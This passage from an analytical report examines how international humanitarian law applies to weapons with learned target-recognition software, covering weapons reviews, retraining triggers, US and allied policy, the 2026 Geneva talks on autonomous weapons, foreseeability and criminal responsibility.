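| Trench line | 90 | 10 | 85.5 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Occupied town | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

At the trench line almost everyone the drone flags is a fighter, but in the town about two in three of the people it flags are civilians. The real figure for the town would probably be worse, because walls and smoke would raise both error rates and enemy fighters might dress as civilians. Whether the drone can be called discriminate therefore depends on place and opponent, much as it depended on range for the Orkan, although a gunner can measure range before firing.

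Even with reliable figures, the reviewer has no agreed standard to compare them with. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate for identifying people, and the judges in the Martić case did not set a maximum dispersion for rockets either. Reviewers could require the drone to make no more mistakes than soldiers do at the same task. This is a sensible minimum, but armies seldom measure how often soldiers misidentify people. An average could also hide a serious fault, since a drone might make half as many mistakes as soldiers overall and still regularly mistake farmers carrying long tools for riflemen.

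Before the war, a lawyer could in principle have objected that Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. A learned network has no such criteria to examine, so the review has to rely on tests, which may never have shown the network a farmer.

### Conditional approval

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a weapon for only some circumstances. The conditions of approval could follow the weapon's operational design domain. For the drone that mistakes radiators for people, approval might be limited to attacks on vehicles, on open ground, in clear air, at least 500 metres from any building, and in flights of no more than ten minutes.

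The drone can mostly enforce limits on time and area itself, but a condition such as "no civilians nearby" gives civilians little protection if the drone has to check it with its own recognition system.

Someone also has to notice when soldiers ignore a condition of the drone's approval. California could bar Waymo from freeways because an outside regulator was following the company's incidents and could withdraw permission, but armies mostly supervise themselves. Narrower conditions also make the drone less useful for the missions the army wanted it for. Approval for open ground in clear air does not help a brigade that has to fight in a ruined town, and its commander will be under pressure to stretch the conditions.

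### Software that may not count as a weapon

A review of the drone could miss the most important learned model. Suppose a program on a server identifies enemy positions in video, and a person approves each one and sends the coordinates to an ordinary artillery unit. The shells passed their review decades ago. Because the program doesn't fire anything, an official could class it as an information system and not send it for legal review.

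Article 36 covers "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, which is probably broad enough to include such a program, but states read it differently. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that American policy treat software that commands munitions as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that people still think of autonomy as a property of the drone, although the software commanding the drones increasingly makes the lethal decision. The proposal would close part of the gap but is less clear about software that only recommends targets. CSIS wants to include anything whose actions can lead to a kill, yet the wording of its definition would leave out a program whose suggestions a person approves, even without really checking them.

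Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, proposes that states review functions as well as hardware, which avoids the question of what counts as a weapon. The reviewer lists the tasks that the law of war used to leave to people, such as identifying a target, estimating civilian harm and calling off an attack. For each task that software now performs or influences, the reviewer asks which legal rule applies and whether the software and its users together can comply with it. The server program would need a review because it identifies targets, whatever its official category.

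This seems the best way to find out what needs examining, but reviewers must still decide how well the system has to perform to pass. Some functions are much harder to test than others. Engineers can test identification on labelled pictures, but they have no such labels for whether expected civilian harm is excessive, because experienced commanders may disagree about the same attack. Testing each function alone can also miss faults that arise when several work together.

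### When a retrained weapon is new

Lawyers generally accept that a state should review a weapon again after a significant modification. Such modifications to a rocket, such as a new warhead, are rare, but engineers may retrain a drone's network every few weeks. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing a version can take longer than building the next one. If a review takes ten weeks and a company retrains every three, the army will be on its fourth version when the lawyers approve the first.

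Reviewing every version in full would therefore either stop the updates or make the reviews meaningless. The alternative is to agree beforehand on what triggers a new review:

- a new kind of target or mission;
- a new region, season or sensor;
- an enemy countermeasure that makes the system less accurate;
- an accident, or a decline in performance in use;
- an update that changes the system's answers on a stored set of difficult cases.

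Most of these are easy to apply, but updates are difficult. A trigger based on the amount of new data would be unreliable, since even a tiny change to the data can alter many answers. Overall accuracy is also a poor trigger. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 of 1,000 stored pictures wrong, but only 20 of those pictures are the same. Both versions are 95% accurate, but the new one gets 30 pictures wrong that the old one got right. If most of those 30 show people carrying shovels, a lawyer ought to see them. Engineers could send the lawyers only the changed answers, although these won't reveal new mistakes on kinds of pictures that the stored set lacks.

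If a weapon keeps learning during a mission, there is no time even for this. A reviewer could approve how it learns but would not know what it will have learned by the evening. A more cautious approach would be to let a copy learn from the day's recordings, test the copy overnight, and load it into the drones only if it passes. This replaces continual learning with frequent retraining and loses some of the speed that made continual learning attractive.

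Triggers for a new review also depend on someone monitoring the system after deployment, because otherwise nobody will notice that a drone's accuracy, for example, has dropped. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors questioned ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it once it was in service. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from more than 300.

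### Lawyers inside the company

Wood and Hamilton propose that review run alongside development. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers within defence firms, which could ask them for advice at any time. A lawyer who joined the drone's developers in the first month might ask what happens near heated buildings, while pictures of them were still easy to add. If a review begins only when the weapon is ready, a fault found then may force the company to redo every version built on the faulty one. The advisers would also know what evidence the final reviewers need and could make sure engineers collected it.

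Lawyers who have spent two years helping to build a weapon may find it hard to judge it unlawful. They will have made friends at the company, and rejecting the design would mean admitting that their own advice had failed. A similar problem arose in civil aviation, where American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the conflicts of interest in that arrangement. The risk is somewhat smaller for weapons reviews, because the armed forces would presumably pay the legal advisers, whereas Boeing paid the employees who did its certification work.

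Wood and Hamilton present the advisers as help for companies, not as extra oversight, so as a safeguard one lawyer can advise the company and another, who has never worked with it, can make the final decision. The second lawyer should also receive a record of the advice, including any that the company rejected. Companies could choose whether to ask for advice, so the arrangement would probably help careful firms most and do little about careless ones. The second lawyer would have better evidence, but all of it would still come from tests, because the arrangement doesn't make the network any easier to interpret.

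### Three American checks

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but it has reviewed its weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974. Lawyers ask whether a weapon's intended use would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned type. Wood and Hamilton distinguish this legal review from two other checks that draw on the same evidence. One is test and evaluation, which establishes what the weapon can do. The other is a review by senior officials, before development and again before fielding, under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

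The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It replaced a policy from 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but hardly any new limits on what companies may develop. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of such weapons.

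The directive requires a system to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. But the senior review applies mainly to weapons that select their own targets. If an operator selects the target and the drone only follows it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and usually exempt. A drone whose learned tracker loses a truck behind trees and then follows a bus could still fall into this category, so the exemption does not match the risk from opacity well. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also describes weapons capable of full autonomy that the military fields as semi-autonomous.

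Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the senior review is. Nobody had submitted a weapon for it by 2021, and in June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had still said little about which weapons it had applied the policy to.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the version available to companies and lawyers.

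The memorandum gives some indication of what the update should contain, though its aims are in tension. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness is demanding because it includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, where testers have the least evidence about how a learned recogniser will perform. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A jammed drone would seem to fail this requirement, unless the Pentagon accepts limits that engineers build in before launch.

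Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough. He asked the Pentagon whether it had sufficiently analysed the added risks to American soldiers, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets (Gallego, 2026). After the Patriot shootdowns, the question about friendly fire is reasonable even for people who care only about military effectiveness. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, recommends that Congress write the revised rules into law once they appear.

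The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill, completed on 10 June, would make the directive's existing review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing and create a database of failures and near misses. Reviewers could use the database to decide when to re-examine a weapon. The draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A drone can store the picture, the version of the network and the score of 0.95, but nobody yet knows how to record a network's logic in a form that a lawyer could follow. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

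In an order of 28 September 2026, the Pentagon shortened its reviews of weapons for shooting down drones, whether or not they contain learned software. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, adds that officials must treat delay as an operational risk.

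Much of this is defensible, because a base without working defences is also in danger and the ten days start only when the evidence is complete. For learned systems, much depends on what counts as a material change. If an unchanged launcher receives a retrained recogniser, a hurried official could easily consider it the same system. The order also spares non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, although the crew may rely on a sensor's software to identify an approaching aircraft as hostile.

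*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under the corrected version of 5 November, completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's chief lawyers through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The correction also removes a sentence about coordinating a review before fielding. Because the task force exists partly to get these weapons into use quickly, its adviser may face the same kind of pressure as a lawyer inside a company, although the change is not evidence that anyone has influenced a review.

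### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia are bound by Article 36 and have published their review methods. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre review a weapon at several stages of its procurement, so they can object before the design is final. This has some of the advantages of Wood and Hamilton's proposal, but the lawyers stay outside the company. They also consider how the law may develop, which is useful for a weapon that could be in service for 30 years.

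Australia described its weapons review process in 2018 at the international talks on autonomous weapons, and a year later set out a wider "system of control" in which legal review is one layer. Other layers include design, testing, operator training, limits on where and how a commander may use the weapon, and evaluation after use. A condition set by the lawyers can become part of an operator's training and a commander's orders, and a mistake in the field can lead to a new review. This system suits learned weapons better than a single approval does, provided that people report the mistakes.

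Neither country's published method sets a maximum error rate or a limit on how many retrained versions one approval can cover. Both countries also generally keep individual reviews confidential, so it is hard to tell whether their lawyers would treat a new set of weights as a new weapon.

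## Does the law of war require that a weapon's behaviour be foreseeable or explainable?

After lawyers have approved a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, a commander still has to judge whether each attack with it is lawful. The main rules are in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I. Both articles depend on what the commander can expect the weapon to do, but neither mentions software or requires anyone to explain how a weapon works.

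### What a commander must expect

Article 51 prohibits attacks that commanders do not direct at a specific military objective, or that they carry out with a weapon they cannot direct or limit as the law requires. They also may not attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" is excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated". Article 57 adds duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must:

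- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it to a minimum;
- refrain from the attack if they may expect excessive civilian harm;
- cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

A commander who has lost the link to a drone can no longer cancel its attack, so the duties before launch matter more.

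Kwik and Van Engers infer from words such as "may be expected" and "anticipated" that the rules rely heavily on foreseeability. A commander who acts rationally and in good faith does not break the rules through bad luck or a reasonable mistake. In 1948, for example, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had feared a Soviet advance that never came, but the judges accepted that he could honestly have believed it was coming, given the information he had.

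A commander's honest expectation about civilian harm is not enough to make an attack lawful. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. This standard is important for opaque weapons because, if only the commander's actual expectations counted, a commander who never looked at a drone's test results would expect less harm and so be freer to use it.

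### Fifty military vehicles among ten thousand civilian ones

Suppose a region contains 50 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. A drone's recogniser, which its manufacturer could truthfully advertise as 99% accurate, flags 99% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. If it sees every vehicle, it will flag 49.5 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones on average, so about two thirds of its alerts will be for civilian vehicles.

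If the commander launches ten such drones, and each attacks the first vehicle it flags, six or seven will probably hit civilian vehicles. A commander who knows this can hardly claim to be directing the attacks at military objectives. The commander also can't excuse the harm to civilians as incidental, because the proportionality rule covers civilians harmed in an attack on a military objective, and most of these attacks would not be on one.

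The same recogniser may be lawful to use in other circumstances:

| Circumstances | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole region | 49.5 | 100 | 67% |
| The whole region in rain that triples the false alerts | 49.5 | 300 | 86% |
| The whole region, with a person who rejects 90% of the civilian alerts and 10% of the military ones | 44.6 | 10 | 18% |
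| One road near the front, with 40 military and 100 civilian vehicles | 39.6 | 1 | 2.5% |

To act lawfully, the commander therefore needs to know several things before launch, including roughly how many military and civilian vehicles are in the search area. That estimate comes from intelligence, and no explanation of the network could supply it. A recogniser whose workings anyone could understand would produce the same 100 false alerts if it had the same error rates.

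The commander also needs error rates for conditions like those of the attack, and an idea of which civilian vehicles the drone mistakes for military ones. A hundred false alerts would endanger 200 people if each were for a car carrying two, but 3,000 if each were for a bus carrying 30. The commander also needs to know how the enemy could make the errors worse, and whether the drone will stay on the chosen road.

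Opacity makes the error rates and their pattern harder to know, because people can learn them only from tests or use. To reduce the civilian share of alerts across the whole region to 10%, the drone could wrongly flag only about 0.055% of civilian vehicles. By the rule of three, testers would need to show it about 5,500 civilian vehicles, in conditions like those of the region, without a false alert to be 95% confident that it met this limit. For the road near the front, an error rate of 1% might be good enough, and testing that would take only 300 vehicles.

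### The argument that fully opaque weapons break the law

Kwik and Van Engers go further and argue that states may be unable to use fully opaque weapons lawfully at all. In outline:

1. A state must be able to establish before use that a weapon is reliable enough to distinguish military from civilian targets.
2. A commander must be able to predict the type and extent of the damage an attack will do, taking into account everything that could affect the weapon.
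3. After a violation, the state must be able to find the cause and prevent a repetition.
4. With a fully opaque weapon, these duties become difficult or impossible to fulfil.
5. A state therefore arguably cannot use such weapons while fully complying with IHL.

The requirement of reliability is sound, but its strictness is open to dispute. Kwik and Van Engers adopt the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. They also accept that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. These views are compatible if a weapon's errors can be foreseeable. Gunners know that some shells will land wide, and roughly how many and how far. Testers can likewise foresee a learned recogniser's error rate, but only for conditions like those they have tested.

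The commander's duty to predict is the best-supported premise because it closely follows the wording of Articles 51 and 57. Commanders have always had to consider wind, visibility and distance. For a weapon with learned software, Kwik and Van Engers add the number of other people and vehicles present, whether they are friendly, hostile or neutral, and possible enemy countermeasures. A small change in any of these could affect how the weapon performs.

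The duty to find the cause of a violation also exists, but it supports the conclusion less strongly. A conventional missile can destroy most of the evidence of its own malfunction, but lawyers do not normally consider it unlawful for that reason.

The argument depends most on the claim that full opacity makes these duties impossible to fulfil, but Kwik and Van Engers concede that a commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand. They don't expect commanders to trace an algorithm in the field while lives are at stake. They cite a suggestion that it would probably be enough to understand the weapon's inputs and outputs, including how the surroundings and the commander's own instructions affect its behaviour. They want developers to work this out during design and pass on the known weaknesses, along with simple rules about when not to use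 the weapon.

But testers can learn much about how inputs affect outputs without looking inside the network. Suppose they fly the vehicle drone in rain, dust and fog, over villages and open ground, and record its errors in each. The commander then has a fair understanding of how the surroundings affect the drone, although nobody can explain why it flagged a particular bus. If such a drone no longer counts as fully opaque, the argument mainly rules out poorly tested weapons. To rule out well-tested ones too, Kwik and Van Engers would have to show that tests cannot give commanders enough foresight. They could probably show this for a contested city, but not for an empty sea.

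They note that IHL does not explicitly prohibit opaque AI, and write only that "an argument could be made" against its use. In their last sentence, they state more firmly that pursuing performance while sacrificing all interpretability would not conform with IHL.

### Is foresight possible without explanation?

The main reply is that IHL requires foreseeable effects, not explanations. Commanders lawfully fire guided missiles without having read a line of their software.

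This reply has support from governments and organisations that otherwise disagree. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains automatic transcripts of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. On 1 September, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants strict new rules, told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack, and therefore to anticipate, direct and limit them. Singapore described the legal standard as "prospective and not of perfect prediction". The next day, according to the transcript, the United States objected to any abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, saying that IHL contains no such norm.

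Others reply that people cannot foresee a weapon's effects without understanding the weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, argued in March 2026 that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends on the system being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 2 September, Pakistan argued in more detail that people can judge an attack beforehand only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). It added that they can investigate the attack and hold someone accountable only if the system is traceable and explainable.

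Pakistan's version of the argument supports part of the reply it was meant to answer, because it requires explainability only after the attack. The better argument for explanations before an attack is that they could help predict a weapon's behaviour in new conditions. If engineers had a theory of the network like the physics behind an airbag, a commander who moved the vehicle drone from a dry plain to a snowy valley could foresee its errors there without new tests.

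So understanding can provide foresight that tests cannot, but that doesn't mean the law requires it. If a commander can't tell what the drone will do in snow, Article 57 already restricts its use there. The commander can wait for tests, choose another weapon, or confine the drone to an area that civilians have left, where most of its mistakes would not harm them. An explanation could justify using the drone in more places, but current explanation tools would seldom be good enough for this.

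This answer is difficult to apply because commanders have to recognise when conditions are new. A commander under attack may decide that light snow is close enough to the dry plain where the weapon was tested. Whether that decision is lawful depends on what a reasonable commander would have thought, and courts have little experience of what such a commander would know about neural networks. Armies could make the standard clearer by writing the tested conditions into their orders. A commander who ignored them would then find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unexpected.

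### Software that judges proportionality

A commander may also use a decision-support system to estimate whether the civilian harm from an attack would be excessive. This involves estimating the harm and the military advantage, and weighing one against the other.

American planners were already using software to predict blast damage around targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Engineers can check such a program fairly well, because physics and tests let them predict what a bomb will do to a concrete wall. It is harder to predict how many people will be inside a building.

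Suppose a learned model estimates this from mobile-phone signals, after training in a district where 80% of residents had a phone switched on. It is then used in a besieged district where 1,000 people remain but power cuts have left only 100 phones working. If the model still relies on the old ratio, it will estimate 125 residents, and a commander who sees only that number may expect an eighth of the harm that the attack could do. A commander who knows that the estimate comes from phone signals can ask about the power supply. To do so, the commander needs to know a little more than the model's error rate, but does not need an explanation of the network's inner workings.

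People disagree more about whether software should do the weighing. Sceptics cited by Kwik and Van Engers argue that only people have the intuition to judge whether an attack would cause too many civilian casualties. Supporters could answer that a program would at least treat similar cases alike.

Training such a program is also a problem, because developers have no facts against which to check whether ten civilian deaths are excessive for the destruction of a radar. They can check a vehicle recogniser, by contrast, because each vehicle either is or is not military. They could train a model on commanders' past decisions, but it would then reproduce those commanders' standards, including any unlawful ones. Nobody could say how often the model was wrong when it gave an attack a score of 0.93 for "proportionate".

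The legal case for requiring explanations is therefore stronger here than in target recognition. Article 57 requires people to make the decision, and a commander who accepts the 0.93 without knowing what harm and advantage the program compared has arguably not made the judgement. A safer design would present the estimated harm, its sources and its uncertainty, and leave the weighing to the commander. It could also warn of a nearby school that the commander had overlooked. Armies could use its output as grounds for cancelling an attack, but never as authorisation to launch one.

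### The Geneva talks before September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the treaty has 128 parties and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

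The group's draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so it mostly left out decision-support systems whose suggestions a person approves. The draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. It listed ways to keep the effects foreseeable, including limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, but did not require explanations. It also recommended that states prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission.

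These limits would help the commander with the vehicle drone, because a small area and a short flight make it much easier to find out which vehicles the drone could meet. However, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in January regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put it back in a draft final report that he circulated on 7 July, which the UN's disarmament office lists (UNODA, 2026). In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the draft's main provisions. Paragraph 32 kept the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate and function. The ICRC considered that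 the two paragraphs together put IHL's existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it becomes civilian again when they get off, and a drone may not detect the change. The restriction would prevent this kind of mistake, but it would not prevent a network from misclassifying a bus as a tank.

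### How the four terms disappeared

The group discussed the four terms on 2 September. The chair had proposed removing "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" because he thought it ambiguous. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, or for any complex system. This was a fair objection to the wording, since even the vehicle drone on the road near the front makes some mistakes, but restoring "adequately" would have resolved it.

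Russia objected more broadly that the terms were unclear and that it could not tell how states would apply them in practice, though it offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates also pointed to the lack of agreed definitions. The United States was willing to accept testing of a weapon's reliability if the text tied this to the existing rules on attacks. It considered the ban in paragraph 32 unclear and redundant, but could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects.

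A separate rule on autonomous weapons would partly repeat Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. But the United States is not a party to the Protocol, and a separate rule would make it clearer that a commander must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the particular circumstances, not just in general.

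On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the group that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language under IHL but that many others considered the paragraph very important. He had removed explainability but kept the other three terms, according to the transcript of the afternoon session. Chile and Stop Killer Robots objected to the removal. A speaker from Nottingham University argued that the terms were familiar in AI and robotics and defined each one. For example, traceability would mean recording and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and predictability would mean reliably anticipating its behaviour in foreseeable conditions of use.

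These definitions would have answered part of Russia's complaint, and they are easier to meet than they sound. Engineers can already record a drone's pictures, scores and software version, and predict its error rates in tested conditions. Explainability is harder to achieve, because engineers often cannot faithfully explain why a network produced a particular output. A rule that required such explanations for every autonomous weapon could exclude most learned recognisers.

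The group adopted its final report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reported that the final version removed predictability, reliability and traceability as well. It said Russia and the United States were among the states that had weakened the text by insisting on changes. Austria also complained, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

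One general requirement did survive, which is that the "use and anticipated effects" of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". The chair told the same meeting on 8 September that the measures for reducing risk rest on this requirement. It is close to the input-output understanding that Kwik and Van Engers would accept for a commander. Because it covers "different circumstances", an overall accuracy of 99% would not satisfy it. But it sets no standard for how well people must understand the effects, or how they should show that they do.

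It is less certain that the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects survived in its July form. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye listed a paragraph 32 among the mandatory provisions shortly before the adoption. The ban had been paragraph 32, but the group had since deleted and renumbered some paragraphs. Türkiye also stressed that the text created no new obligations. A state bound by Article 51 would have to respect that article's limits whether or not the ban survived.

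### The November mandate

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to start negotiations immediately. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

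Russia had set out its position in September. It accepted that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and that people must control them, but wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. It saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions and thought such weapons could reduce harm. The United States also preferred to clarify how the existing rules apply. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more meetings, smaller groups for technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It wanted more work on when states should review a modified system, an important question for weapons that engineers retrain every few weeks.

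Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference replaced it with "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

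The ICRC still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The expert group could restore the terms it dropped in September, perhaps with definitions, before its work ends in 2028, but under the consensus rule the states that objected to those terms can object again.

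## Who is responsible when the cause of an unlawful strike cannot be established?

Suppose a drone loses its link over a ruined town, classifies several radiators as fighters, and dives into a flat where a family is sheltering. The explosion kills the family and destroys the drone's computer. The army may learn within an hour that civilians have died, but not whether the network misclassified the image, a sensor failed or an officer gave the drone the wrong street.

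### Duties after a suspected violation

The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I require states to act against violations by their own forces. Kwik and Van Engers divide this duty into suppression and repression. Suppression is everything a state can do to stop violations and prevent their repetition, including investigations, new instructions and discipline. Repression means criminal trials, which the treaties require for the most serious violations, called grave breaches. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a grave breach if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury.

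| Duty | Evidence needed | Lost through opacity | Lost with the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | What the drone detected and did, and what its users knew | The reason for the network's answer | The last pictures and scores, unless the drone sent them |
| Prevent repetition | A fault to repair, or conditions to avoid | Confidence that a repair will work | The example on which to test a repair |
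| Discipline | Orders, training and warnings | Usually little | Usually little |
| Prosecute | A person's intent and knowledge, and often causation | Part of the proof that the person foresaw the result | Evidence that could rule out a broken sensor |

An army can sometimes prevent another unlawful strike without knowing what caused the first. Kwik and Van Engers accept that a state may withdraw a weapon it cannot repair. The state could also ban the drone from towns. Either measure is more dependable than a repair based on a guess, as Waymo's failed freeway update showed, but it has to cover every weapon with the same network, which may mean thousands of drones.

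Disciplinary action depends even less on the cause of the strike. An officer who used the drone near houses despite a written ban disobeyed an order, whatever the network did.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal guilt is harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person who did not mean to cause a consequence must at least have been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have mostly read this to mean near certainty.

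A prosecutor could sometimes meet this standard with test results alone. Take the commander who sends ten drones over a region where two thirds of their alerts are for civilian vehicles. If each drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, the chance that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is

1 − (1/3)¹⁰,

or more than 99.99%. A commander who had read the test results would have known this, and nobody would have to explain the network to prove it. With a single drone the chance is 67%, which is likely but not nearly certain.

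A court could not establish guilt from such arithmetic alone. On the road near the front, only 2.5% of alerts were for civilian vehicles, but 200 attacks there would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle. Almost any weapon will hit civilians if an army uses it often enough, so the court would also have to consider what the commander expected from each attack.

If nobody tested the drone in such conditions, or the commander never saw the results, the commander lacks the required knowledge. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could shield users and designers from responsibility by keeping them ignorant.

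Recklessness is a lower standard. In the version lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, a person is aware of a risk and accepts it. ICC judges allowed this standard in a 2007 decision, but later judges rejected it. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful, but a negligent one could not.

Kwik and Van Engers think that even this lower standard cannot be met if the user knows nothing about how the system works. That seems too generous to the user. An officer who knows that nobody has tested the drone in a town is aware of a risk, even without having thought of radiators. The officer has a better defence if the drone had done well in tests in several towns, because the officer then had good reason to think the risk was small.

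### The trader who asked for a decoy

Courts have already had to find human intent behind a program's actions. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market to move the price, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. Software placed every order, but Coscia's instructions to his programmer were strong evidence of his intent. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

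In a 2018 article, the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee imagined a variant of the Coscia case in which the trader only tells a learning program to maximise profit, and the program learns by itself that fake orders are profitable. Nobody has asked for fake orders, and reading the program's weights would not reveal the strategy. According to Kwik and Van Engers, Bathaee very much doubts that a court could have convicted Coscia without the direct proof of what he had asked for.

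However, the trader in this variant is protected only while he does not know what the program is doing. The exchange's records would show large orders being placed and cancelled all day. If he reads them, understands the pattern and leaves the program running, he has chosen to continue. Likewise, a commander who has read reports of nine attacks on heated buildings cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by the tenth. In such cases, prosecutors would need records of what people were told more than an explanation of the network.

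### Causation and command responsibility

Prosecutors must often show that the accused caused the harm, because a grave breach under the Protocol requires death or serious injury and a national charge of manslaughter requires a death. The Rome Statute crime of directing an attack at civilians is an exception, since it does not require proof that anyone was hurt.

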